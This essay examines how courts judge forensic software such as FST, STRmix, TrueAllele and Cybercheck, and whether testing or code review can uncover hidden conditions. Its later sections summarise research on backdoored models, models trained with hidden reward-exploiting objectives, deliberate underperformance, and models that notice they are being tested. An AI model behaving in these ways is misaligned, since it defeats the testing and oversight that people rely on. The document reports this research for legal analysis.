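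The dispute over inconclusive answers also applies to software. A program may reject a sample as unsuitable, or an analyst may discard a run that looks strange. If the validation report leaves these cases out, the error rate covers only the remaining samples. The opposing party can ask how many were excluded without knowing anything about the tool's code.

Human examiners also differ from software in that a lawyer can question them directly. With software, the lawyer has to question the developer, who may not come to court. McVeigh usefully admitted that he did not know how Taurus made the revolver and that, as far as he knew, nobody in his laboratory had ever failed a proficiency test. But he could not name the smallest number of matching marks on which he had ever based an identification, and according to the second Ames study, examiners set their thresholds unconsciously. Examiners can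 tell a lawyer what they know about their work, but they may not know how they reach an answer.

Inconsistency was among the most damaging findings against the firearms examiners, whereas anyone with access to a conventional program can run it again and get the same answer. This consistency does not rule out a hidden condition, though a judge who applied the reasoning of *Abruquah* to software might count it in the program's favor. A second laboratory that confirms the result with the same version adds no evidence that the program lacks such a condition.

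Human errors also tend to be concentrated among particular examiners. In the first Ames study, five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. A laboratory could retrain or reassign those examiners, but a program's flaws are present in every laboratory that uses it.

Blind testing should be easier with conventional software, which cannot detect that it is being tested. A laboratory can run thousands of mock cases through it, although the analysts who choose its settings would also have to be unaware that the cases are mock. A general-purpose language model may detect that it is being tested, and the laboratory would then face Stout's problem of making the samples look as if they came from a real crime.

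## Whether a hidden condition can be found by testing or inspection

The first Daubert factor is whether a theory or technique "can be (and has been) tested". Nearly all forensic software meets it easily, because anyone with a copy of the program can run it on samples with known answers. Those tests can settle only some claims about the program. Blind testing keeps a laboratory from treating tests differently from real cases, but it reveals a hidden condition only if one of the mock cases triggers it.

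### What a test can settle

When the Supreme Court explained this factor in *Daubert*, it quoted the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that he did not understand what this meant. The claim that a tool has no hidden condition meets Popper's requirement, because a single input on which the tool departs from its documented behavior would disprove it. But the claim covers every possible input, so black-box testing can prove it only by testing them all.

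A DNA program has too many possible inputs to test them all. New York's FST analyzed 15 locations. If ten alleles are possible at each location and a three-person mixture shows between one and six of them, there are 847 possible sets of alleles at a single location and 847¹⁵, or about 10⁴⁴, possible mixtures. That count doesn't include variations in the amount of DNA or the suspect.

A proponent who says that a tool "has been tested" means that people gave it chances to fail and it didn't. The value of that evidence depends on whether the tests were likely to expose a hidden fault.

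Testing can settle some narrower claims. For example, anyone with a working copy of the program could check whether it used all 15 locations on a particular defendant's sample, because that claim concerns only one input.

### Rerunning the evidence with small changes

FST multiplied together a separate likelihood ratio for each location, so changing a suspect's alleles at one location should normally change the overall ratio. A tester could enter a fictitious suspect who differs from the real one at a single location, rerun the sample, and repeat this for every other location. If several different changes at one location all left the overall ratio exactly the same, the program must have ignored that location. On an affected sample, a tester could have found FST's undisclosed function this way in a few dozen runs, without seeing the code, knowing the correct likelihood ratio or suspecting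 the 0.97 rule.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester needs to know how two results should relate to each other, but not the right answer to either. CrowdStrike's experiment with DeepSeek-R1 was similar. The client's identity should not affect the security of the code, so a difference between clients pointed to a problem.

The method is less useful when nobody knows how much a result should change. If a tester halves the amount of DNA and the likelihood ratio falls sharply, the cause could be a hidden branch, a documented threshold or a correct response to weaker evidence. Some programs, including STRmix, also use random sampling, so their results vary slightly from run to run, and that variation could easily mask a small hidden effect.

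### Two programs and one drug package

If rerunning one program leaves doubts, an opponent can run the same sample through another. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal case in which this happened. A man accused of possessing drugs had asked for DNA tests on the packaging. STRmix and its main American rival, TrueAllele, both gave likelihood ratios favoring the conclusion that he had not contributed to the DNA, but STRmix's was 24, while TrueAllele's was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

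Unusually, the prosecution, which Thompson advised, asked the judge to exclude the DNA evidence. The judge held a Daubert hearing but never ruled, and the case ended in a plea agreement.

Thompson compared the two analyses location by location. He traced the gap to several differences in how the programs model a mixture, including what he calls an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele uses at some locations. He also pointed out that the programs received different data. Laboratory equipment turns a DNA sample into a chart of peaks, and small peaks may be real alleles or noise. The laboratory set STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units, while TrueAllele also uses much smaller peaks.

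Both developers' camps replied. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, and two co-authors blame the data for the whole difference (Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2023), in *Commentary on: Thompson WC*). TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. A group that includes STRmix's creator, John Buckleton, also stresses the different inputs in Kalafut, Curran and colleagues' *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). Both groups reran STRmix on the sample:

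| Program and settings | Likelihood ratio in favor of exclusion | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, threshold of 90 | 3.35 | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, threshold of 40 | 24 | The original analyst |
| STRmix, threshold of 25 | 125,000 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| STRmix, threshold of 20 | 30.5 million | Perlin and colleagues |
| STRmix, threshold of 10 | 4.8 million | Perlin and colleagues |
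| STRmix, threshold of 10, assuming three contributors | 4 | Kalafut and colleagues |
| TrueAllele | 1.2 million to 16.7 million | The original analyst |

The two groups' other settings weren't identical, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but they do support the view that the threshold explains most of the gap. When Perlin and his co-authors lowered the threshold from 20 to 10, the number of peaks rose from 38 to 54, but the ratio fell by a factor of six. Their statement that more data yielded more information therefore doesn't quite match what they found.

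A documented threshold setting alone changed one program's result on one sample by a factor of about nine million. Disagreement between rival programs is therefore poor evidence of a hidden condition, because ordinary differences between them can have a far larger effect than a branch like FST's.

Thompson recommends that analysts repeat the analysis of faint samples at several thresholds to see whether the findings change. Kalafut and colleagues strongly disagree, arguing that the analyst would end up with a range of ratios, have no way to know which was best, and be tempted to pick the most convenient. They borrow an analogy about two weather forecasters who disagree. This shows only that forecasts can differ, and a listener needs each forecaster's record to know whom to believe.

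They are right about an analyst who has to report one number. But they also concede that varying the threshold has some merit for testing the programs, which is what an opponent looking for a hidden condition is trying to do. Both sides agree that only samples with known answers can show which threshold is more accurate.

Results from such samples are more reassuring. In *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins ran STRmix and TrueAllele on 48 mock samples, for 152 comparisons with individual people. The programs reached the same conclusion in about 91% of them. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, one program was inconclusive, and in the other two the programs contradicted each other. Agreement was noticeably weaker for people who had contributed less than 100 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* (2026)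 reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code is public, generally give ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other.

Two leading programs also contradicted each other in a real case, *New York v. Hillary* (2016). STRmix gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favor of the suspect having contributed. Kalafut and colleagues quote an email from Perlin reporting that TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match and that most runs favored the suspect not having contributed. They suspect that the threshold again caused the disagreement.

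Agreement between programs also has limits as evidence. Both programs may be wrong if an analyst mistakes noise for an allele and gives them the same faulty data, or if both rely on a mistaken assumption about how DNA degrades.

Comparing a program with its own documentation is a more informative way to look for a branch that the manual omits. STRmix's developers publish a *Summary of miscodes*, which by May 2024 listed 15 faults in the code that had affected reported likelihood ratios. According to the summary, an outside laboratory detected the first fault, which had a very minor effect, by repeating the calculations by hand. Recalculating an affected FST result from its manual should also have given a different total, because the manual told analysts to use every location.

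### Test mixtures that match the case

Rerunning a defendant's sample guarantees that the input is relevant, but nobody knows the right answer. Mock samples have known answers but may have little in common with the case. Abebe and colleagues try to address both problems with a method they call robust adversarial testing, in which the defense chooses the mock samples and how to score the results.

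In their notation, a tool is a function A that turns each possible input into an output. Q is a distribution of inputs, which in practice means a set of test samples of one type. The function check(A, Q) returns "pass" if the tool performs acceptably on Q and "fail" if it doesn't. F is a family of several such distributions. The tool passes the whole test if

check(A, Q) = pass, for every Q in F

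A tool therefore can't make up for poor results on one type of sample with good results on another.

Suppose the evidence is a two-person mixture with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA. The laboratory analyzed it on a certain manufacturer's equipment, and one person probably contributed between two and four times as much as the other. Abebe and colleagues suggest three sets of two-person mixtures for a case like this:

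- Q₁ contains mixtures with 100 to 200 picograms of DNA;
- Q₂ contains mixtures analyzed on that manufacturer's equipment;
- Q₃ contains mixtures in which the contributors' shares are between 2:1 and 4:1.

The defense might then set a maximum false inclusion rate of 1%. If the tool wrongly included 0.2% of non-contributors in Q₁, 0.3% in Q₂ and 2% in Q₃, its average would be about 0.8%, but it would fail because of Q₃. (These rates are invented.)

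The defense would assemble the sets from existing validation data. If the evidence contained about 100 picograms, for example, the defense could take every mixture with 95 to 105 picograms. It could also match on two or more features at once. If too few mixtures match to give a confident answer, the tool fails that check, which gives developers a reason to test more widely.

This is a sensible way to find out whether a tool works on samples like the defendant's. It needs no access to the code, but it does need a working copy of the program, suitable data and somebody to settle disputes. The prosecution could object that the defense had picked known failures, and Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not resolve such objections. The test can also be too strict. Twenty features can form 190 pairs, and if a sound tool had a 5% chance of failing each check by bad luck, it would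 fail nine or ten checks on average. The defense therefore can't simply test every pair and report the worst result.

The main weakness here is the choice of features. None of the three sets above accounts for how common the alleles in a mixture are, which is what activated FST's function. The sets would probably have contained plenty of trigger inputs anyway, but the function barely changed the number of errors, so FST would almost certainly have received the same verdict without it. The defense would have needed a different check, such as whether the program used all the data, and they had no reason to think of one.

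Matching on a feature unrelated to a rare trigger can make the trigger harder to find, because it discards data. Suppose one mixture in 1,000 triggers the hidden behavior, for a reason unrelated to the amount of DNA. A database of 400 mixtures has a 33% chance of containing at least one such mixture. If the defense keeps only the 40 mixtures with the right amount of DNA, the chance falls to 4%.

### What source code review can find

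A person who reads the source code of a conventional program can find an undocumented branch and the exact condition that activates it. To see how much the branch matters, a tester can then construct inputs that meet the condition, or switch the branch off and compare the results, as Matthews and colleagues did with FST.

Developers and prosecutors tend to consider code review unnecessary. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors in *State v. Pickett* to give the defense TrueAllele's source code. The prosecutor asked the court to reconsider (Elson, *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*). She quoted *What can forensic probabilistic genotyping software developers learn from significant non-forensic software failures?* (Buckleton, Curran and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four scientists who work on STRmix. The four knew of no documented case in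 which code review had uncovered a coding fault. In their experience, a test produces an odd result and someone then finds the cause in the code.

The developers say that testing also revealed FST's function, which they call "minor and largely innocuous". Adams gives more credit to his reading of the code. Whichever came first, he found the function only after a federal judge had ordered the laboratory to hand over the code. The developers' record is evidence that most of the faults people find come to light through testing. But it is weak evidence of what code review could achieve, since companies have seldom let outsiders read their code.

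Elson compares forensic software to Microsoft Word, whose users validate it by typing and seeing the right letters appear. The comparison undermines her argument, because a Word user notices a wrong letter at once, while an analyst who sees a likelihood ratio of 200 can't tell that it should have been 40.

She also cites a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, which did not consider source code review useful for establishing facts in court because a rigorous validation study should reveal any errors. FST is a counterexample, because even repeating its validation study would probably not have revealed the function.

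Code review also has limits. Abebe and colleagues point out that a reader can verify that a program implements its statistical model correctly, but can't learn its error rate without running it. A reader may also miss a fault that arises when two reasonable pieces of code interact, as with the adjustments behind FST's negative likelihood ratios. And an expert has to recognize that a branch matters, since a programmer might see a rule that discards locations with very common alleles as harmless cleanup.

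### Examining a model's weights

Code review reveals much less about a neural network, because the conditions that change its behavior depend on its weights. Researchers instead usually record a model's internal activity as it processes an input and look for patterns that suggest a hidden condition.

Inspection can work very well on backdoors that researchers have planted themselves. In 2024, Anthropic trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the internal activity of language models that it had given backdoors. The best probes scored an input with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

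A probe needs access to the model's internals, and it can detect a hidden condition only when the input contains the trigger. The second requirement matters less in court than in a laboratory, because the input of interest is the evidence in the case, and an expert with enough access could run a probe on it without guessing the trigger. But Anthropic cautioned that its probes might have worked so well because of how it planted the backdoors. A condition that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

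Access to a model's weights and training data made the difference in an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the automated systems that score models' answers during training. They then asked four teams to look for anything concerning. The three teams with that access found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. The exercise covered a single model and the teams knew they were conducting an audit, so three out of four cannot be used as a detection rate for a forensic tool.

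In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported a test in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify them. Testing the models' outputs failed because the tampered models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising but still unreliable. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the tampered models' full performance. However, it sometimes improved the untampered models too, so an investigator who relied on it would raise false alarms.

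The best results in these exercises came from people who had the weights, the training data or permission to retrain the model. A defense expert usually has none of these. Because the exercises used language models, it also isn't clear how well the same techniques would work on a small network that classifies gunshots or compares voices.

### Tampering that no feasible test can detect

Better detection tools can't find every hidden condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that nobody else can feasibly detect. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. The company can then sell that service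 to applicants.

Their first result covers black-box testing and applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. Someone who can query both the original and tampered models but lacks the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the two differ. The tampered model would therefore do as well as the original in any validation study a laboratory could carry out.

The second result is more surprising but covers only certain fairly simple types of model. Even an expert who has the complete model and all its training data can't feasibly tell whether it contains a backdoor.

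Both proofs assume that no efficient computer program can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers commonly make such assumptions, and much of the internet's security depends on similar ones. An examiner with unlimited computing power could find the backdoor. The second result does not cover today's large language models, but it doesn't show that they are safe.

Neither result shows that anyone has tampered with a real forensic tool, or that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably leave traces that existing methods can find. An accidental condition should usually be easier to find than these backdoors, because nobody designed it to withstand inspection.

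The trigger inputs are also extraordinarily unlikely to occur by chance, so someone with the key has to make them. A defendant would therefore be at risk only if such a person could alter the evidence file before the tool analyzed it. Evidence about who trained the model and who handled the file would help a judge who was worried about this, but more validation would not.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider how to disarm a backdoor without detecting it. A customer could require mathematical proof that the company that trained the model followed the agreed procedure. But this would take the company considerably more work than the training, and is much harder to arrange if the company supplies expertise as well as computing power. The customer could also train the model a little more, but some of the backdoors survive that.

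Another approach is to add random noise to each input before the model processes it, to try to disrupt the trigger. This resembles rerunning the evidence with small changes and has a similar weakness. The customer has to know roughly how large the tamperer's alterations are, and a tamperer who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger to withstand it.

### Interpretable models or a record of reliability

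If inspection often fails on neural networks, courts could insist on tools that people can understand. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argue for this in *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024). They count a model as opaque if it is too complex to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. They cite research in which interpretable models do as well as opaque ones or better, and they reject the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. They therefore think the government should carry a heavy burden if it wants to use an opaque model in a criminal case.

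Hidden conditions are easier to find in an interpretable model. If a risk score adds points for six facts about a defendant, any condition that changes the score must be in those six lines. But interpretability only helps if people are allowed to inspect the model. People could read FST's code once they had it, which is why Garrett and Rudin object to secrecy as well as complexity. Their claim about accuracy is easier to accept for tables of facts, such as criminal records, than for voice recordings or blurred photographs of faces, where neural networks have been especially successful.

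The philosopher Juan Durán, with van der Vloed and two others, takes the opposing view in *From understanding to justifying* (2024). They accept that people generally can't fully understand how forensic algorithms reach their conclusions, but argue that a court can still be justified in relying on an algorithm if there is good evidence that it is reliable. Durán calls this theory computational reliabilism. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023), he explains that the evidence comes from outside the algorithm and includes validation results, how well the algorithm fits with established knowledge, and scrutiny by the scientific community.

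Courts already judge the reliability of fingerprint examiners and, as in *Florida v. Harris*, drug dogs by how well they perform in tests. It would be odd to require a better understanding of how a program works than of how an examiner with a higher error rate reaches a conclusion.

A hidden condition is close to the worst case for this theory, because a tool can build up an excellent record while failing every time on a few inputs. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a similar objection about errors that are too rare to affect the statistics but serious enough to undermine trust in the algorithm. Durán replies with further conditions meant to prevent such errors. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but someone still has to show that a particular tool meets those conditions. For an unknown trigger, the evidence would have to come from the testing and inspection methods whose limits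 are at issue.

Singh and Devi (2026), in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, take a position between the two. They argue that a court can't meaningfully assess an algorithm until its owner reveals its design, data and validation procedure, but they would not exclude every model that people can't interpret.

Garrett and Rudin have the stronger argument when an interpretable tool performs about as well as an opaque one, because choosing the opaque tool gives up the best chance of finding a hidden rule without improving accuracy. Where no such interpretable tool exists, a judge who insisted on interpretability might have to rely on a human examiner, whose reasoning is no easier to inspect. A record of reliable performance may then be the best evidence available, provided that the record covers samples like the one in the case and that people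 with no stake in the tool have tried hard to make it fail.

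## Peer review, general acceptance and control of software versions

Peer review brings in people with no stake in a tool, but they seldom get to try to make it fail because journal referees don't usually receive the program. For a validation study, they read a manuscript describing the program's statistical model, the test samples and the results. They look for mistakes in the model, badly chosen samples and conclusions that go beyond the results. Sutton (2021), in *United States v. Gissantaner*, quotes an earlier court's description of peer review as "anonymously reviewing a given experimenter's methods, data, and conclusions on paper".

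A referee could therefore have questioned FST's statistical assumptions, but could not have seen the function that dropped locations. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that the description of a method fits a class of possible programs, which may process data differently or set different thresholds.

### Who wrote the TrueAllele studies

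Mark Perlin, whose company sells TrueAllele, co-wrote seven of the eight validation studies that Abebe and colleagues found listed in a scientific review. The eighth thanks him and two of his employees for their guidance. According to Cen and colleagues, the New Jersey court in *State v. Pickett* counted seven peer-reviewed studies, six of them by Perlin, and the seventh acknowledged his involvement. More recently, in *United States v. Anderson*, prosecutors presented 42 validation studies of TrueAllele to a federal court in Pennsylvania. Eight were peer-reviewed, and Perlin co-wrote seven of those (Bove, 2026).

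Developers can reasonably reply that they know the tool best and that outside laboratories also validate it before using it in casework. For STRmix, Sutton cites a peer-reviewed article that pooled validation data from 31 laboratories. Users have also found faults in STRmix that its developers had missed.

Independent authors are useful even if the developer is honest. Developers test the features they think matter. If they overlooked a possibility when writing the code, they will probably overlook it again when choosing the test samples. Thirty-one laboratories that follow the same guidelines may also choose similar samples.

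### *United States v. Gissantaner*

Police answering a 911 call in Michigan found a pistol in a chest in Daniel Gissantaner's house. The chest belonged to his roommate. Gissantaner was a convicted felon and could not legally possess a gun. An analyst found DNA from three people on the pistol. The STRmix software attributed 7% of the DNA, about 49 picograms (eight or nine cells), to the third person, and calculated a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favor of Gissantaner having contributed.

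The trial judge, Janet Neff, appointed two experts of her own. Both thought STRmix reliable in general, but one did not think it reliable for this sample. Neff excluded the result, mainly because the police laboratory had not properly validated the program for samples this complex, according to Duke Law's *Amicus brief in Gissander* (2020).

The appeals court reversed her decision in March 2021. Sutton, who wrote the opinion, discounted the doubtful expert because he was president of the firm that employed Gissantaner's own expert. He then worked through the Daubert factors:

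| Factor | What the court relied on | What this could reveal about a hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Scientists can make mixtures with known contributors, and have tested STRmix on them | One that those mixtures trigger, if it visibly changes the answer |
| Peer review | More than 50 articles, at least two by people unconnected with the program's development | One that follows from the published model, but not one that exists only in the code |
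| Error rate | STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of 300,000 non-contributors | A limit on how often it causes false inclusions in similar samples |
| Standards | The laboratory followed guidelines from an FBI-sponsored group | Little directly, though following them makes relevant tests more likely |
| General acceptance | More than 45 American laboratories use STRmix, including the FBI's | One that produces results odd enough for a user to notice |

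Sutton read the testing factor generously. Under *Daubert*, judges consider whether a technique "can be (and has been) tested", and Sutton wrote that the meaning of the words in parentheses was unclear. He left disputes about whether the testing was adequate mostly to the jury. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was meant to stop judges from leaving too many such questions to juries, but in 2026 Bove still agreed with "substantially all" of Sutton's points.

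On the error rate, Sutton noted that most of the false inclusions had low likelihood ratios, whereas Gissantaner's was 49 million. There is sound mathematics behind this. Take any evidence E for which the ratio is at least x. By definition,

P(E, if the suspect did not contribute) = P(E, if the suspect contributed) ÷ LR ≤ P(E, if the suspect contributed) ÷ x

The sum over all such evidence is at most 1/x, because the probabilities on the right cannot add up to more than 1. A non-contributor should therefore receive a ratio of 49 million or more at most once in 49 million comparisons.

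The proof assumes that the program calculates the ratio correctly. If a hidden condition multiplies some ratios by a million, the proof no longer holds. In *Anderson*, where TrueAllele gave a ratio of 11.5 trillion, the government's expert used the strength of that ratio to estimate an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. By the rule of three, confirming such a low rate directly would take around 440 trillion comparisons without an error. The estimate is what the statistical model implies if the software works, so it can't be evidence that the software works.

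Rule 702 also requires that a method be reliably applied to the case. The Michigan laboratory had tested a mixture in which one person contributed only 3.2% of the DNA, or 32 picograms, a harder sample than the one from the gun. However, the data it supplied did not include the likelihood ratios or false positive rates from its tests on such mixtures. Sutton answered that the government had offered more data and Neff had declined it, and that the defense could raise any gaps on cross-examination. That seems fair to the government, but it means the court admitted the evidence without knowing exactly how well the program had done in the laboratory's tests on similar samples.

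### Which experts have to accept the program

General acceptance depends on which community a court treats as relevant. Neff gave some weight to the continuing controversy over STRmix among computer scientists. In *Anderson*, two defense experts testified that computer scientists and software engineers did not generally accept TrueAllele. Bove held that the relevant community was forensic DNA identification. He reasoned that almost every science uses software, and that it was hard to see where a duty to consult software engineers would end.

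He is right that such a duty could become unmanageable. But a forensic geneticist who accepts TrueAllele is mainly vouching for its model and its results on known samples, while a software engineer is more likely to ask about undocumented branches and untested changes. If the field is defined to exclude software engineers, its acceptance is weak evidence about the tool, however strong it is about the method. Sutton noted that another appeals court had found FST generally accepted even though only one laboratory had ever used it.

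The standards factor raises the same issue. Bove relied on 2015 guidelines from the FBI-linked Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods and on a 2020 national standard for validating probabilistic genotyping systems. Perlin's company wrote its own account of how TrueAllele complied with the 2020 standard, and the defense disputed parts of that account. The defense also wanted TrueAllele to meet standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Bove took no position on whether meeting them would be technically worthwhile, but held that this was not a legal reason to exclude the evidence.

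Software engineering standards typically cover how programmers specify, check and change code. A branch like FST's is introduced during those steps, so the defense's request was relevant. Its case was weak in other respects. One of its experts cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code but identified none in TrueAllele, although he had seen some of its source code in another case.

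Outside experts also lack data to work with. In December 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published the final version of its review of DNA mixture interpretation. According to Bove, the final version kept a passage from the draft about the shortage of public data for assessing these programs independently. Bove replied that courts had never treated further external review as decisive.

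### Faults in particular versions of STRmix

When judges find that a field accepts STRmix, they seldom ask which STRmix. Sutton's opinion does not give the version that the Michigan laboratory used, so a reader can't check it against the developers' public list of faults. The list shows why that matters. Each of the 15 faults affected only certain versions, and most needed particular circumstances. Until somebody found them, they were hidden conditions in a tool that courts were relying on. STRmix gives these examples, among others:

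| What set off the fault | Versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starting several analyses between midnight and 1 a.m. | Before 2.3.07 | All of them used the same random numbers |
| More than 2,147,483,647 steps in a calculation | 2.0, and 2.4 to 2.7.0 | Usually an error message, but occasionally a wrong ratio, typically too low |
| Entering a single detected peak twice | 2.0 to 2.6 | A wrong ratio in a few specific circumstances |
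| Certain computer speeds and types of disk, among other things | 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 | Some settings could change unexpectedly |

The midnight fault came from a formula that multiplied the day, hour, minute and second to get a starting point for the random numbers. In the first hour of the day, the hour is zero, so the product is zero. A laboratory that validated the software during office hours would never have met this condition. The fault with very long calculations is worrying for a different reason, which is that the developers had corrected it in the 2.3 series, but it came back when they made later versions more efficient.

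New York's laboratory adopted STRmix version 2.4.05 in January 2017 and moved to 2.4.08 in June 2019 after a performance check, according to NYC OCME. Version 2.4.05 contained six of the 15 listed faults, four of which were gone by 2.4.08. Their effects were mostly small, but a court that accepted the laboratory's use of STRmix in 2018 was accepting a version that contained these faults.

The best-documented fault came to light in Queensland, Australia. In December 2014, the state's health department reported a puzzling case to Forensic Science South Australia, one of the organizations behind the program. The fault could operate only if several things were true at once, as STRmix (2016) explains:

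- the analyst had assumed that a known person, such as the victim, contributed to the mixture;
- the prosecution's hypothesis also included at least one unknown person, so the mixture had three or four contributors;
- the unknown person could have had the same DNA profile as the known one;
- no location ruled out the suspect.

The developers had thought this combination quite unlikely and had not specifically tested it. They issued a corrected version within a week. The South Australian laboratory then reviewed about 17,000 past calculations and found 15 that met the conditions and had a corrected ratio more favourable to the defendant. In the worst case, the ratio fell from about 12.6 million to 500,000. The laboratory reissued five statements. In New Zealand, seven of about 3,700 profiles had to be re-examined, but no statement had to be reissued. STRmix reports no known false inclusions.

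Fifteen in 17,000 is about one in 1,100. At that rate, a study of 439 randomly chosen samples would have had a 68% chance of missing the fault. The true rate of trigger inputs may have been higher, because the developers thought the error could go in either direction and the 15 include only cases where it hurt the defendant.

STRmix's developers argue that because so many people have checked the program, any remaining errors are probably very small and in parts of the code that rarely run. It is plausible that the remaining errors are in rarely run code, but they could still be large, since heavy use does little to expose a serious error that almost never occurs. The fault list is also the developers' own account, and it can include only faults that somebody has found. Even so, an opponent who knows the version number can look up its listed faults, which FST's opponents could not do.

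### Connecting the tested program to the one used

A validation study is evidence about a case only if the laboratory used the same program in the study and the case. Version numbers help, but a programmer can change the code and forget to change the number. A *cryptographic fingerprint*, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from the program file, is more dependable. Changing anything in the file changes the string completely, and for the formulas now in common use, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string.

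If New York's laboratory had recorded FST's fingerprint at the time of its validation study, anyone with the fingerprint of the casework version could have seen that the two didn't match. The mismatch would not have shown what had changed or whether it mattered. For that, an opponent needs a change log, which lists what the programmers altered and ideally how much the changes affected the results. In *Anderson*, the government gave the defense such a log for TrueAllele. But a log's author may leave out changes they consider unimportant, and New York's laboratory did not think its change to FST needed reporting.

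After a change, laboratories should also test the new version, preferably on the samples used to test the old one. When STRmix (2020) investigated a fault in version 2.3.07, it ran the same mixtures through that version and the next. The likelihood ratios for true contributors hardly differed between versions, but those for non-contributors varied more. A study that used only true contributors might have missed the problem.

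Copies of a program with matching fingerprints may still behave differently, because settings and equipment also matter. When San Diego's police laboratory upgraded to STRmix 2.6, each DNA testing kit required a different amount of adjustment, according to the San Diego Police Department (2019). Two laboratories with identical copies of version 2.6.1 could have had different results because one had a faster computer. In that case, the program printed the altered setting in its report, so a careful reader could have spotted it.

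To make a result reproducible, a laboratory has to keep the input file, the settings and the program. If the program uses random numbers, the laboratory also has to keep their starting point. An expert can then repeat the analysis exactly, or vary one input at a time. An exact repeat shows only that the reported result came from that program.

### Cybercheck

Cybercheck lacked almost all of these controls. Its Canadian vendor, Global Intelligence, told police that more than 700 algorithms could place a suspect at a crime scene using only public data. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process was fully automated. Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) found 13 cases in which prosecutors planned to use its reports at trial.

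One of them concerned a shooting in Akron, Ohio, on August 2, 2020. According to the defense lawyer, a police employee mistyped the date and requested a Cybercheck report on whether Phillip Mendoza was at the scene on August 20. The report placed him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. A later report gave the correct date but was otherwise identical, including the time of day and the wireless devices that Mendoza's "cyber profile" had supposedly contacted.

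The typing mistake was an accidental metamorphic test, because it changed one input and the output should have changed too. The company stood by both reports and said it was not uncommon to find the same profile and device in a place on another date. That could explain a second visit, but it is hard to believe that the second visit began at exactly the same time and lasted just as long. Prosecutors withdrew the report two days before a Daubert hearing, and Mendoza later pleaded guilty.

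Nobody could investigate further, because Cybercheck did not record where it found its data, how it connected them or how it calculated its accuracy figures. Mosher said that storing everything would take zettabytes (trillions of gigabytes), and that a skilled investigator could find the same information independently. Specialists consulted by Wired doubted the second claim, since records of which device joined which network are not normally public. In Texas, Cybercheck reported that a suspect's profile had contacted a printer near a murder scene. After nobody could locate the printer, prosecutors dropped the report halfway through Cybercheck's only Daubert hearing so far.

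Mosher testified that Cybercheck had put someone in the wrong place in only one of about 2,900 searches, an error rate of 0.03%. But no study using cases with known answers supported that rate, and some customers had a very different impression of its accuracy. An email provider told Ohio investigators that an address in one report had never existed.

Courts have disagreed about whether to admit Cybercheck evidence. A New York judge barred it because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted, according to an NBC News report in the AI Incident Database. Several Ohio judges excluded it unless the defense could see the source code. An appeals court reversed that exclusion for two defendants in *State v. Carr* (Sutton, 2024), an opinion by a different Judge Sutton. Wired describes the court's reasons as unrelated to whether the technology worked. In two other murder trials,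 the defense did not challenge the Cybercheck reports, and both defendants were convicted.

STRmix is much easier to trust than Cybercheck, even though STRmix had proven faults and Cybercheck had only suspected ones. When the Queensland fault emerged, laboratories could find the affected cases, recalculate the results and correct their statements. If Cybercheck had a similar fault, nobody could work out which of its roughly 24,000 searches were wrong.

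### AI services that vendors update

A laboratory that uses an AI model over the internet may be closer to Cybercheck's position than to STRmix's, even if the vendor is honest. The model runs on the vendor's computers, so the laboratory can't take its fingerprint, and the vendor may replace it between the validation study and the case. Cen and colleagues warn that a vendor may update or retire a model before anyone can examine the version at issue. They add that parties already dispute whether companies must keep old versions and logs.

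Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 reacted differently to the mention of a benchmark, which suggests that even a small update can matter. New York's laboratory spent almost two and a half years on one version of STRmix, which gave it time for proper testing. A laboratory could not repeat a full validation study every time a vendor adjusted a model.

It could instead run a fixed set of known samples before and after each case. With 100 samples, it would have about a 95% chance of catching a change that gave wrong answers on 3% of inputs, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the change affected one input in 1,000, the chance would be about 10%. The samples would also have to stay secret, or the vendor might train a later model on them.

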